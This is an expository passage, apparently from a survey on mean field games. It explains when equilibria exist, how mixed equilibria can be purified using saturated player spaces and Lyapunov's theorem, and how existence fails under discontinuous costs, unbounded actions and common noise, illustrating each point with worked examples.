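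Sometimes one participant, such as a central bank or a dominant firm, is large enough to affect everyone. In *Major-Minor Mean Field Game of Stopping*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a discrete-time game in which a continuum of minor players choose when to stop, while a major player chooses either actions or a stopping time. Because minor players observe the major player's state, the mean field gives a distribution of minor players for each possible history of the major player, rather than a fixed path. Yu and colleagues assume finitely many periods and major-player states, which leaves finitely many histories and keeps the set of mean fields compact.

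The direct fixed-point argument would map each mean field to the set of the minor players' responses to at least one of the major player's best responses. This set is convex if the major player has only one best response, but it may not be if there are several, as an example based on the payoffs in Yu and colleagues illustrates.

The game has three periods, 0, 1 and 2. The major player earns 0 for stopping in period 0 and 1 for stopping later, so it is optimal to stop in period 1 with any probability p and otherwise in period 2. A minor player earns 1/2 for stopping in period 0 and 1/3 for stopping in period 2. A minor player who stops in period 1 earns 1 if the major player also stops then and 0 otherwise. Minor players see whether the major player stops in period 1 before they decide whether to do the same.

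If p = 0, all minor players stop in period 0. If p = 1, they all stop in period 1. In the second case the major player never continues, so the mean field may also specify that the minor players would stop in period 1 if it did. In the average of these two mean fields, half of the minor players stop in period 0, and the other half stop in period 1 whatever the major player does.

This average is not a best response to any p. Half of the minor players would stop in period 0 only if waiting gave the same expected payoff, so that p + (1 − p)/3 = 1/2 and p = 1/4. But with p = 1/4, the major player sometimes continues, and the minor players who waited should then stay until period 2 and earn 1/3 instead of 0. As in the room game, a choice that does not affect payoffs when its situation never arises lowers them after averaging, because the situation can then arise.

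Selecting one best response for the major player does not help in general, because the selection may jump where two actions tie. Yu and colleagues instead add an entropy term like Cui and Koeppl's, with weight λ > 0, to the major player's objective only. The major player's best response is then again unique and continuous in the mean field, and it chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the reward from a plus the value of what follows. The map now has convex values and a closed graph, so a regularised equilibrium exists for every λ > 0.

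The last step is to let λ go to 0. By compactness, a sequence of regularised equilibria has a convergent subsequence. If one of two actions is worse by a margin d, its probability is at most e^(−d/λ), which is about 0.00005 for d = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. In the limit, the major player therefore uses only optimal actions. The entropy term also disappears, since it is λ times an entropy of at most ln 2. In the example, once period 0 has passed, the major player splits evenly between periods 1 and 2 for every λ, and minor players wait because waiting gives them a payoff of 2/3.

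With a continuum of actions, the entropy may tend to minus infinity as the choice concentrates on a few actions. Yu and colleagues bound the entropy's absolute value by a multiple of |ln λ|, so the entropy term vanishes as λ tends to 0, because λ|ln λ| does. This bound requires rewards and transition probabilities to be Lipschitz continuous in the major player's action, and the action set to have no infinitely thin spikes. The minor players' optimality carries over to the limit by Berge's theorem, and the limit is an equilibrium of the original game, which has no entropy term.

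### Computing a mixed equilibrium from pure responses

Luo and colleagues compute equilibria of Bertucci's game by fictitious play, in which players repeatedly respond to an average of past behaviour. Each round has three steps:

1. Given the average density m̄_n, solve the obstacle problem backwards in time for u_{n+1}.
2. Compute the density m_{n+1} that results if everyone leaves as soon as leaving is optimal.
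3. Set m̄_{n+1} = δ_{n+1} m_{n+1} + (1 − δ_{n+1}) m̄_n.

Averaging the pure responses gives a mixed strategy. In the stay-or-leave game, suppose the initial guess is that everyone stays and δ_n = 1/n. The responses then alternate between everyone leaving and everyone staying, and the average share present, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, ..., converges to 1/2. With δ_n = 1 there is no averaging, and the share alternates between 0 and 1. With δ_n = 1/2 it approaches a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3.

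The convergence theorem requires that the δ_n have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and that the game be a potential game, in which the running cost, adjusted for any leaving cost, is the derivative of a function F of the density. In the stay-or-leave game, the cost 2m − 1 is the derivative of m² − m, which is lowest at m = 1/2. Each round changes F by at most δ_n times a term that is never positive, plus a constant times δ_n². The average can move any distance because the δ_n have an infinite sum, while the finite sum of squares limits the total error. Luo and colleagues prove that the sequence has at least one limit point and that every limit point is a mixed equilibrium. They do not prove that the whole sequence converges, and they give no rate.

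In the first numerical example, players move along a line. They lose more the further they are above the average position of those still present, but gain from staying longer. This game has a pure equilibrium. Convergence is fastest with δ_n = 1, although this choice violates the condition on the squares.

The second example has no such shortcut. Players drift towards the centre of a square and pay a running cost of −0.2 + 3m(x), so they want to leave crowded places. With δ_n = 1, the final density alternates between two profiles. With δ_n = 1/n, the average settles within 160 rounds, while the pure responses keep changing. With δ_n = n^(−0.51), which also satisfies both conditions, the oscillation dies out more slowly. Luo and colleagues measure the error in the density against their own result for δ_n = 1/n, so this comparison shows only that the two choices agree. The exploitability, which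 can be computed without a reference solution, also becomes small for both, though it does not fall steadily.

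## When the randomisation can be removed

Purification replaces a randomised equilibrium with a deterministic one that yields the same population distribution. In games that satisfy a convexity condition, a player can replace a mixture of actions with one action that has the same average effect. In other games, different players take different actions in the proportions that the mixture prescribes. With infinitely many actions, this sometimes requires modelling the population with a space that has more measurable sets than the unit interval.

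### One action in place of a mixture

The existence theorem for continuous time gives a relaxed equilibrium. Lacker turns it into an equilibrium in strict controls under an extra assumption that goes back to Filippov's work in control theory. For a one-dimensional state, let

K(t, x, μ) = { (b(t, x, μ, a), σ(t, x, μ, a)², z) : a in A and z ≤ f(t, x, μ, a) }.

For each action, the set K(t, x, μ) contains the action's drift and squared volatility, paired with every reward up to the one it earns. If K(t, x, μ) is convex for all t, x and μ, then for every mixture of actions there is a single action whose drift and squared volatility equal the mixture's averages and whose reward is at least as high as the mixture's average.

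The assumption typically holds when the action set is convex, the drift is affine in the action, the volatility does not depend on the action, and the reward is concave in the action. Suppose that a player chooses a speed a between −1 and 1 and receives the reward −a². An even mixture of the speeds 1 and −1 gives an average reward of −1, while speed 0 gives the same average drift and a reward of 0. In the sawtooth problem, the same mixture gives a reward of 0 and speed 0 gives −1. No other speed gives zero drift, so K is not convex.

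The condition is less natural when players control the volatility. Let σ = a, with a between 0 and 2 and no drift. An even mixture of 0 and 2 has an average squared volatility of 2, which only a = √2 reproduces. If the reward is −a², the mixture and the single action both give −2, and K is convex. If the reward is −a, the mixture gives −1 and the single action about −1.41, so K is not convex. In this example the reward has to be concave as a function of a², and concavity in a is not enough.

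The conversion starts with the averaging step described earlier, which makes the control depend only on the time and the current state. Suppose that players start at 0 with volatility 1, and that each tosses a coin at the start to choose speed 1 or −1 and then keeps that speed. At time t the positions of the two groups are normally distributed around t and −t, with variance t. Comparing their densities shows that a share 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) of the players at x have speed 1. At x = 1 this share is 88 per cent at every time, so the average speed there is 0.76.

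In the process given by Brunick and Shreve's mimicking theorem, a player at x has drift tanh x and no longer needs to remember the coin toss.

The theorem preserves the distribution at each time, but not necessarily the distribution of whole paths. Suppose there is no noise, and half the population moves from −1 to 1 at speed 1 while the other half moves from 1 to −1 at the same speed. The groups meet at 0 at time 1. The distribution of positions at each time is the same whether they pass through each other or everyone turns back. In both cases, velocity is the same function of time and position, except at the moment of meeting. If the groups pass through each other, a player's direction after time 1 depends on where that player started. So, as Lacker points out, the state need not be a Markov process even when the control depends only on the time and the current state. It is one if the volatility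 is nondegenerate and players do not control it.

The last step uses the convexity of K. At each time and state, the averages of drift, squared volatility and reward lie in K, so some action matches the average drift and squared volatility and gives at least the average reward. Lacker uses a measurable selection theorem to choose these actions measurably in t and x. The distribution of the state process depends on σ only through σ², so the same process solves the equation with the selected actions.

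Players affect one another only through the state distributions μ_t, which the new control leaves unchanged, so each player faces the same control problem as before. The new control gives at least as high a payoff as the old one, which was optimal, so it is optimal too. It also produces the state distributions that players took as given, so it is an equilibrium.

The new control cannot earn more than an optimal one, so the selected actions must earn exactly the mixture's average reward. If the drift is affine in the action, the volatility does not depend on it, and the reward is strictly concave in it, any mixture of different actions earns strictly less than the average action, so every relaxed equilibrium is already strict. In the coin-toss example, with an effort cost of a², the players at x = 1 incur a cost of 1 per unit of time, which they could reduce to 0.58 by moving at the average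 speed.

This argument needs more care when players respond to one another's actions. Replacing an even mixture of 1 and −1 by 0 leaves the average action unchanged but reduces the average squared action from 1 to 0. Djete and Touzi allow such responses in a one-period game if the population affects the dynamics only through its state distribution and finitely many averages of functions of states and actions. The set they assume to be convex contains these averages together with the distribution of the next state and every payoff up to the one attained, so a replacement has to preserve the averages as well. In their continuous-time model, the population matters only through its states, players do not control the noise, and the payoff depends only on the distribution of the final state. Since there is no running reward to preserve, they assume convexity only for the set of actions and the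 set of available drifts. They also assume that the payoff is concave in the distribution of the final state.

### Dividing the population

The convexity condition fails in the crowd-avoidance game because no single action is halfway between left and right. Sending half of the population each way is still an equilibrium, but the players then no longer share a strategy.

If all players have the same payoff function, a continuum of players can always reproduce a mixed equilibrium using pure actions, even if there are infinitely many actions. Let μ be an equilibrium on A = [0, 1] and number the players from 0 to 1. Player t chooses the smallest action a for which μ([0, a]) is at least t. The distribution of actions is then μ, and almost every player uses an optimal action because μ puts all its weight on optimal actions. In the game with payoff a² + a − 4am, players up to 1/2 choose 0 and the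 others choose 1. For a general compact metric action set, such an assignment exists if the players form an atomless probability space (one in which every set of positive weight contains a subset of smaller positive weight), because any distribution on the action set is then the distribution of some function on the players.

When players have different payoff functions, an action in the support of the equilibrium distribution may not be optimal for every player. Schmeidler's theorem still gives a pure equilibrium if there are finitely many actions and payoffs depend on the other players only through μ.

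The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium profile and groups the players by their sets of optimal actions against μ. With d actions there are at most 2^d − 1 groups. Within each group, the mixed profile gives a total weight to each optimal action. The group has no atoms, so one can divide it into pieces with exactly these weights and assign one action to each piece. Every player's action is then optimal, and the total weight on each action is unchanged.

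In the three-route game with a toll for visitors, residents made up 0.7 of the drivers, of whom 0.6 took route 1 and 0.1 took route 2. They could produce this traffic by each taking route 1 with probability 6/7 and route 2 otherwise. If we number the residents from 0 to 0.7, those up to 0.6 can instead always take route 1 and the rest always take route 2, which produces the same traffic.

This division may no longer work if payoffs depend on more than the number of drivers. Suppose that resident t drives a vehicle of weight t and that the total weight on each road also matters. The residents' vehicles weigh 0.245 in total, so if each resident took route 1 with probability 6/7, route 2 would carry a weight of 0.035. The vehicles of the residents between 0.6 and 0.7 weigh 0.065 in total, which is too much. If the residents between 0.3 and 0.4 take route 2 instead, their number is 0.1 and their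 vehicles weigh 0.035, and both match the totals under randomisation.

Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that such a division exists. If ν_1, …, ν_k are finite atomless measures on the same space, then by this theorem the vectors (ν_1(S), …, ν_k(S)) for all measurable sets S form a convex and compact set. In the example, the set of all residents has the vector (0.7, 0.245) and the empty set has (0, 0), so by convexity some set of residents has 6/7 of both totals, which is (0.6, 0.21). Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz extended the result in the early 1950s to several actions and to probabilities that differ between players. A pure profile can then reproduce the totals of a mixed one for any finite number of measures.

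With finitely many players, an exact division of the players may be impossible. According to *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, a crowding game with n players always has a pure equilibrium if all players contribute equally to crowding, but may have none if their contributions differ.

### Private information in place of a coin

Although a single player cannot be divided between actions, the player's action can depend on private information. Matching pennies, for example, has no pure equilibrium. Suppose each player also observes a number drawn uniformly from [0, 1], independently of the other's number and with no effect on payoffs. The rule "heads if the number is below 1/2" is deterministic, but the opponent, who does not see the number, expects heads with probability 1/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use this rule.

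Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal in 1982, and later Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, proved general theorems of this kind for games with finitely many players and actions. In the simplest version, no single observation has positive probability, observations are independent across players, and each player's payoff depends on the others' observations only through their actions. One player's observations then take the place of the population in Schmeidler's theorem, and the opponents care only about the total probability of each action. Independence is essential in the matching-pennies example because, if both players saw the same number, each would know what the other would do.

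In a mean-field game, a player's state can serve as the private observation. If heights in the crowd-avoidance game have a continuous distribution and do not affect payoffs, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use the pure strategy "go left if shorter than the median".

### A game in which no division works

Schmeidler's theorem assumes finitely many actions. In *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum*, Khan, Rath and Sun (1994) gave counterexamples showing that one cannot relax the restrictions on the size of the action set. This settled questions open since Schmeidler's paper. In their best-known example, the players are the points t of [0, 1] with Lebesgue measure, the actions are the points of [−1, 1], and player t's best replies to the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] are t and −t.

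One payoff that gives these best replies is the following. Let W be the 1-Wasserstein distance between μ and the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], let ℓ = W/2, and let

u_t(a, μ) = −| |a| − t | + a ℓ sin(πt/ℓ),

where the last term is 0 if ℓ = 0. The payoff is continuous in a and μ. Its first term is highest at a = t and a = −t. The second term favours t if the sine is positive and −t if it is negative. It is too weak to make any other action optimal, because W is at most 1 and so ℓ is at most 1/2.

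Only the uniform distribution can be an equilibrium distribution. Suppose there were an equilibrium with W > 0. The sine changes sign at ℓ, 2ℓ, 3ℓ and so on, so almost every player has a unique best reply. Players between 0 and ℓ choose t, players between ℓ and 2ℓ choose −t, and so on in alternating stripes. The resulting distribution is within ℓ of the uniform one, because in each half of [−1, 1] the surplus in one stripe almost offsets the deficit in the next. Then W ≤ ℓ = W/2, contradicting W > 0.

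In *Pure-strategy Nash equilibria in nonatomic games with infinite-dimensional action spaces*, Sun and Zhang use alternating stripes in the same way for a different game.

If W = 0, every player is indifferent between t and −t. Let S be the set of players who choose t in a pure profile. For the actions to be uniformly distributed on [−1, 1], the share of players choosing an action between c and d must be (d − c)/2 whenever 0 ≤ c < d ≤ 1. So S must contain exactly half of the players in every interval.

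No Lebesgue measurable set has this property. By Lebesgue's density theorem, at almost every point of a measurable set S, the fraction of a small interval around the point that lies in S tends to 1 as the interval shrinks. Here that fraction would always be 1/2, which contradicts the theorem because S has positive measure, namely 1/2. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one in which each player tosses a fair coin to choose between t and −t.

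Pure profiles can come arbitrarily close to equilibrium. If players are divided into 100 equal stripes that alternate between playing t and −t, the distance W is 0.005, and nobody can gain more than 0.005 by switching.

Lyapunov's theorem does not help, because it can preserve only finitely many totals and this equilibrium specifies one for every interval of actions. Sun and Zhang find the same obstacle when actions belong to any infinite-dimensional Banach space. In their example, player t is indifferent between 0 and an action ψ(t) when the average action takes a certain value. To produce that average, the players who choose ψ(t) would have to make up half of the population. They would also have to be split equally between the two parts of the interval of players, for each of infinitely many ways of dividing it in two. No measurable set of players satisfies all of these conditions.

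A game with only two actions can lack a pure equilibrium if payoffs depend on which players take each action. Khan, Rath and colleagues give an example in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*. Each player in [0, 1] chooses heads or tails and wants to avoid the choice that is more common among younger players. Let t be a player's age, and let D(t) be the share of the population younger than t choosing heads, minus the share younger than t choosing tails. D starts at 0. It cannot become positive, because wherever it is positive players choose tails and D falls. Similarly, it cannot become negative, so D must be 0 at every age. But if every player makes a definite choice, D has slope 1 or −1 at almost every age and so cannot be constant. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

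The difficulty also arises in games with few players and private information. *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1999) gives a two-person game that has no pure equilibrium, although the game meets every hypothesis of the earlier existence theorems except the one on the action sets.

### Saturated player spaces

In the game with best replies t and −t, an equilibrium needs a set S of players that contains half of every interval. Such a set can exist if we replace the Lebesgue interval with a larger probability space.

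Keisler and Sun (2009), in *Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary*, define saturation, the property needed to remove the randomisation. Let X and Y be complete separable metric spaces and let τ be a probability distribution on pairs (x, y). An atomless space of players I has the saturation property for τ if, for every measurable f from I to X with the same distribution as x, there is a measurable g from I to Y such that the pair (f, g) has distribution τ. The space is saturated if it has this property for every X, Y and τ.

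In the example, let f(t) = t, and let τ be the joint distribution of a uniform number and an independent fair coin toss. A saturated space has a function g that assigns heads or tails to each player so that exactly half of the players in every interval have heads. The Lebesgue interval has no such g, but it does have functions whose joint distributions with f converge to τ, such as those that alternate between heads and tails in ever finer stripes. Keisler and Sun show that every atomless space has such approximations. On a saturated space, whenever approximate solutions of this kind exist, an exact one does too.

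A space is countably generated if countably many sets generate all its measurable sets, up to sets of weight 0. An atomless space is saturated exactly when no part of it with positive weight is countably generated. The Lebesgue interval is countably generated, because the intervals with rational endpoints suffice. For this reason, Khan, Rath and colleagues (2015) say in *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games* that it has too few measurable sets to model a continuum of players who act independently. A product of copies of [0, 1] is saturated exactly when it has uncountably many factors. Some extensions of Lebesgue measure to more subsets of [0, 1] are also saturated.

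Let A be an uncountable compact metric space of actions and let I be an atomless space of players. Keisler and Sun proved that I is saturated if and only if every game with players in I, actions in A and continuous payoffs u_t(a, μ) has a pure equilibrium.

Saturation is sufficient because Mas-Colell's theorem gives an equilibrium distribution τ over pairs of a payoff function and an action. The game is a function f from players to payoff functions, and the distribution of f is the marginal of τ on payoff functions. Saturation then gives a function g from players to actions such that (f, g) has distribution τ. Because τ is an equilibrium distribution, g(t) is optimal for almost every player t.

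To prove the converse, we need a game without a pure equilibrium for each atomless space that is not saturated. Such a space has a countably generated part whose measurable sets have the same structure as those of a Lebesgue interval, up to sets of weight 0. There is no intermediate class of spaces, because Keisler and Sun prove that an atomless space is saturated if it has the saturation property for even one distribution τ in which x has no atoms and for which the Lebesgue interval lacks the property.

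Saturation is not needed if there are only countably many payoff functions, because one can group players by payoff function and divide each group as in the case of identical players. Saturation is also not needed if there are countably many actions and payoffs depend only on μ. The counterexample on the Lebesgue interval needs a continuum of payoff functions and a continuum of actions.

### A fact about games or about the model

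The failure on the Lebesgue interval is a property of either the games or the model, depending on what a player's label t represents.

If t is only a name, the lack of a pure equilibrium comes from the model. The game about age has a pure equilibrium for every finite number of players, in which players alternate between heads and tails in order of age, starting with heads for the youngest. Each player then has at least as many younger players who chose the other side as chose their own. In the limit, the Lebesgue interval records the players' ages but not whether their positions in the sequence were odd or even, which determined their choices. An atomless Loeb space, which is constructed in nonstandard analysis from a formally finite but infinitely large set, keeps this information. The set of players in odd positions is measurable and contains half of every interval. All atomless Loeb spaces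 are saturated.

Khan and colleagues make the same point with a sequence of finite games that converges to the game about age. Each finite game has a pure equilibrium, but the limit game on the Lebesgue interval has none. On a saturated extension of the interval, the limit game does have a pure equilibrium. Khan and colleagues also prove that limits of pure equilibria are always pure equilibria of the limit game when the player space is saturated, and that this can fail without saturation.

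If a strategy may depend only on t, the game itself has no pure equilibrium. Suppose that t is a player's state in a mean-field game, such as income, and that all players use the same strategy. A pure strategy is then a measurable function of t, and the density argument shows that no such function is an equilibrium. Enlarging the player space restores a pure equilibrium only by letting players with the same income act differently, according to a further characteristic that does not affect payoffs.

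That characteristic cannot be a function of income. A list of measurements also cannot completely describe a saturated population. Keisler (2025), in *Probability Theory with Continuous Model Theory*, notes that a probability distribution on a separable metric space is never saturated, including distributions over infinite sequences of real numbers. For the game with best replies t and −t, however, one more number per player is enough if it is uniformly distributed and independent of income. Each player can choose t if that number is below 1/2 and −t otherwise. The strategy is then deterministic, as it is with private observations in matching pennies, because the coin toss is now part of the player's state.

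## Where the proof breaks down

The existence proofs above need payoffs that vary continuously with the population and a compact set of strategies or responses. If either is missing, a game may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Existence then depends on other features of the game, such as players' tendency to imitate each other, or on a weaker definition of equilibrium.

### A cost that jumps

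Doncel and colleagues give a game with two states in which every player starts in state 1. Action b moves a player from state 1 to state 2 at rate 1, action a leaves the state unchanged, and nobody returns to state 1. Action a has cost 0. Action b has cost −1, a reward, while the share m₂ of players in state 2 is at most one half, and cost 1 when the share is higher. These costs do not depend on a player's own state, and players discount the future at rate β.

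The share m₂ can only rise, so a player does best to choose b until the last moment at which m₂ is at most one half, and a from then on. Because the cost of b is never exactly 0, a player is never indifferent, so mixing is never optimal.

If everyone chooses b, m₂ equals 1 − e^(−t) and reaches one half at t = ln 2. If everyone stops choosing b at that moment, m₂ stays at exactly one half, b keeps its reward, and the best response is never to stop. If everyone instead continues beyond ln 2, however briefly, m₂ passes one half and the best response is to stop at ln 2. So "stop at ln 2" and "never stop" are best responses to each other, and no strategy is a best response to itself.

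| Population | Player stops at ln 2 | Player never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at ln 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Never stops | 1/2 | 0 |

This game resembles the crowd-avoidance game, except that no mixture makes both choices equally good. If a share p of the population never stops and the rest stop at ln 2, the reward from never stopping is 1 when p = 0 and 0 for every positive p, so it never equals 1/2.

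The proof fails because the best-response map does not have a closed graph. For every n, if the population stops at ln 2 + 1/n, the best response is to stop at ln 2. As n grows, the population's path converges to the one that stays at one half, but the best response to that path is never to stop.

Changing the cost at a single point restores an equilibrium. If b costs 0 when m₂ is exactly one half and everyone stops at ln 2, both actions cost the same from then on, so stopping is optimal. Any higher cost at that point would also work, as would a continuous cost that rises linearly from −1 at m₂ = 0.49 to 1 at m₂ = 0.51. The original game still has approximate equilibria. If β = 1 and everyone stops at ln 2 + ε, nobody can gain more than ε/2 by switching.

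Doncel and colleagues note that, without Lipschitz continuous transition rates, the equation for the population may have several solutions or none, so a strategy may not determine the population's path.

### Discontinuities that do no harm

In the two-state game, a player can obtain a reward of at most 1/2 against populations that go slightly past one half, but can obtain 1 against the population that stops at one half. Balder's theorem for games with a continuum of players excludes such cases. It allows discontinuous payoffs as long as they do not suddenly fall at a limit and the highest obtainable payoff does not suddenly rise there.

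Carmona and Podczeck (2013), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with a Measure Space of Players*, replace this condition with a weaker one, continuous security, which they extend from games with finitely many players. In a finite-player game, continuous security requires that, near every action profile that is not an equilibrium, each player i has responses that guarantee some payoff α_i even if the others change their actions slightly. It also requires that, at every nearby profile, some player's action lies outside the convex hull of the actions that would earn that player at least α_i. Roughly, some player can make an improvement that survives small changes in what others do. In the two-state game, never stopping is not such an improvement, because its advantage disappears as soon as m₂ exceeds one half. Carmona and Podczeck use their theorem to prove that an optimal income tax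 exists in several models in the tradition of the economist James Mirrlees.

Random noise can also make a discontinuity harmless, as in Lacker's theorem for games with nondegenerate noise. Lacker's proof replaces the discontinuous data with averages over small neighbourhoods, finds an equilibrium of each smoothed game, and takes a limit. For payoffs that depend on rank, Pólya's theorem gives the continuity needed in the limit, because when distributions converge weakly to one with a density, the shares at or below x converge uniformly in x. The smoothing argument fails in the two-state game because the limiting population stays after time ln 2 at the point where the cost jumps.

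### Players who imitate one another

In the crowd-avoidance game, the best response jumps downwards across the diagonal. If players instead want to do what others do, the best response is increasing, so it can only jump upwards. A function from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump cannot take the function from above the diagonal to below it. So an increasing function from [0, 1] to itself always has a fixed point, even if discontinuous.

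Tarski's theorem states that every increasing map F from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set where every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Let x be the least upper bound of all points y with y ≤ F(y). Each of these points satisfies y ≤ F(y) ≤ F(x), so x ≤ F(x). Applying F to both sides gives F(x) ≤ F(F(x)), so F(x) is itself one of the points y. Hence F(x) ≤ x, and therefore F(x) = x. The proof uses neither continuity nor convexity.

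In *Submodular Mean Field Games* (2019), Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues apply the theorem to players whose state is a number that moves with a controlled drift and some noise. One distribution is higher than another if, for every s, it has no more players at or below s. The costs are submodular, meaning that the extra cost of being in a higher state does not rise when the population's distribution becomes higher. An example is the cost (x − m)², where x is the player's state and m is the population's average state.

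The best response then rises with the population. Let μ̄ be higher than μ, and let X̄ and X be the optimal paths against them, driven by the same noise. By switching controls when the paths meet, a player can follow the lower of the two paths or the higher. Against either population, moving from X̄ to the higher path changes the cost by as much as moving from the lower path to X. This change cannot be negative against μ̄, because X̄ is optimal there. Submodularity makes the change from the lower path to X at least as large against μ, so the lower path costs no more than X against μ. Dianetti and colleagues assume that the optimal path is unique, so the lower path must be X, and X never lies above X̄.

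One example has a discontinuous cost. Each player's cost is half the squared velocity, integrated over time, plus (x − c)², where x is the final position and c is 1 if the population's average final position is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose everyone starts at −1/2 and moves without noise for one unit of time, at a velocity between −1 and 1. If c = 0, the best response is velocity 1/3, which leads to −1/6. If c = 1, it is velocity 1, which leads to 1/2. Both outcomes are equilibria. Now reverse the rule, so that c is 1 when the average is negative and 0 otherwise. The best response to c = 0 gives a negative average, which makes c equal to 1, and the best response to c = 1 gives a positive average, which makes c equal to 0, so there is no equilibrium. Mixed strategies do not restore existence, because the best response to each value of c is unique.

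Tarski's theorem also gives a lowest and a highest equilibrium. With continuous costs and linear dynamics, repeated best responses starting from the lowest possible population path converge to the lowest equilibrium, and those starting from the highest path converge to the highest. The lowest equilibrium need not have the lowest cost, although it does if costs rise with the population distribution. Submodularity is roughly the opposite of the Lasry–Lions condition, so there are often several equilibria.

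A set of several best responses need not be convex. Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2022), in *A unifying framework for submodular mean field games*, show that each population has a lowest and a highest best response and that both rise with the population. Always selecting the highest therefore gives an increasing function, to which Tarski's theorem applies. This approach covers finite-state games in discrete time, singular controls and states with reflecting boundaries.

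Tarski's theorem also covers stopping games in which staying becomes more profitable when others stay. The distribution of remaining players has total mass at most 1, and the order compares these distributions. If the flow payoff in the stay-or-leave game were 2m(t) − 1 instead of 1 − 2m(t), everyone staying until the end would be an equilibrium, and so would everyone leaving at once. The same is true if the flow payoff is 1 when at least half the players are present and −1 otherwise. René Carmona, François Delarue and Daniel Lacker applied the theorem in this way to a model of bank runs.

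### Actions without a bound

If actions are unbounded, the best responses may lie further and further out, with no fixed point. Lacker's example has dX = α dt + σ dW, with σ constant, and each player maximises the expected value of

−∫₀ᵀ α_t² dt − (X_T + c m_T)²,

where m_T is the population's average final position. Lacker sets c = −(1 + T)/T and assumes that the average starting position m₀ is not 0. If T = 1, then c = −2, so each player wants to finish at twice the average final position.

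Suppose players expect the average final position to be M. A player who starts at x and ignores the noise minimises a² + (x + a − 2M)², which gives the speed a = M − x/2 and the final position M + x/2. With or without noise, the average final position is then M + m₀/2. This differs from M by m₀/2 whatever M is, so no guess is correct. Every population path has exactly one best response, so convexity is not the problem.

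An equilibrium exists for every other value of c. For T = 1, its average is m₀/(2 + c), which is 10m₀ for c = −1.9 and −10m₀ for c = −2.1. A speed limit also restores existence. If everyone starts at 1, there is no noise and speeds cannot exceed K, then everyone moves at speed K in equilibrium, whatever K is. These equilibria diverge as K grows, so no subsequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

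Lacker's growth condition excludes this game because the cost of effort and the final penalty are both quadratic. If the final penalty were |x − 2M| instead of its square, the pull towards the target would be constant. With everyone starting at 1 and no noise, all players would then move at speed 1/2 and finish at 1.5 in equilibrium. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since equilibria exist for the other values of c even though both costs are still quadratic. When players receive a large enough quadratic reward for distance, there may be no optimal control for any population, and therefore no equilibrium.

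### A shock that hits everyone

With independent noise, individual shocks average out, and the population follows a deterministic path. A common noise, such as a movement in a market price, affects everyone and does not average out. Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games with common noise*, write the state equation as

dX = b dt + σ dW + σ₀ dZ,

where W is the player's own noise and Z is the common noise. (They write B for Z.) The population distribution is now random, and consistency requires μ to be the distribution of X given Z.

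The unknown is therefore a path of distributions for every possible history of Z. Unless there are finitely many histories, as in the game with one major player, the space of these families of paths is too large for the usual compactness arguments. Conditioning on Z may also fail to preserve limits.

The messaging-app game shows the second problem. Suppose everyone observes a number Z, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], which has no effect on payoffs, and everyone uses app A if the nth binary digit of Z is 1 and app B if it is 0. This is an equilibrium for every n, since all players know which app the others will use. As n grows, the joint distribution of Z and the chosen app converges to that of Z and an independent fair coin toss. Given Z, the probability that players use app A is 0 or 1 for every n, but it is 1/2 in the limit.

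If players knew only which quarter of the interval contains Z, the conditional probability of app A would be 1/2 for every n from 3 onwards, and also in the limit. This is why Carmona and colleagues first replace the common noise with an approximation that takes finitely many values. Conditioning is then continuous enough for Kakutani's theorem to give an equilibrium in relaxed controls. They then refine the approximation, show that the joint distributions of the noises, population, controls and states are tight, and take a limit.

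In the limit, μ may depend on more than Z. Carmona and colleagues therefore weaken the consistency condition so that μ is the distribution of X given both Z and μ. They call a solution under this condition weak, and call it strong if μ is a function of Z. In the example, a public coin toss, independent of Z, decides which app everybody uses. Given Z alone, each app has probability 1/2, but given Z and μ, everyone uses the app that μ indicates. Even when σ₀ = 0, a weak solution may have a random population path.

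Weak solutions exist under growth and continuity conditions close to Lacker's. Under a further convexity assumption, players need neither relaxed controls nor extra randomness of their own. If any two solutions driven by the same noises coincide, every weak solution is strong, as in Yamada and Watanabe's theorem for stochastic differential equations. The Lasry–Lions condition guarantees this uniqueness.

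*Strong solutions to submodular mean field games with common noise* (Dianetti, 2022) proves that submodular games with multidimensional states have strong solutions even without uniqueness. Tarski's theorem applies directly to the set of population paths that depend only on Z, because it needs upper and lower bounds within this set instead of compactness.

### Probabilities that are only finitely additive

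Compactness and continuity depend on which probabilities count as mixed strategies. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of a countable union of disjoint sets is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive probability need only satisfy this rule for finite unions. On the interval (0, 1], for example, there is a finitely additive probability that gives probability 1 to (0, ε) for every ε > 0 and 0 to every single point. It represents a choice "just above 0". It is also a limit point of the point masses at 1/n, which have no limit among ordinary probabilities on this interval.

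*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that every game with bounded payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies, for any number of players and with no topology on the action sets. Here, probabilities converge if the average of every bounded function under them converges. Under this convergence, the set of finitely additive probabilities on any set is compact, and the average of every bounded payoff is continuous. For finitely many players, the proof takes a limit point of approximate equilibria of finite games with ever more actions. This limit point is an equilibrium because the finite games eventually include every possible deviation.

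In one example, two shops choose locations on a street of length 1, where customers are spread evenly and go to the nearest shop. The first shop must locate between 0 and 0.8, the second between 0.8 and 1. If both choose 0.8, they share the customers equally, so the first shop wants to be as close to 0.8 as possible without reaching it. No countably additive equilibrium exists. In a finitely additive equilibrium, the first shop locates "just below 0.8", the second locates at 0.8, and their shares are 0.8 and 0.2.

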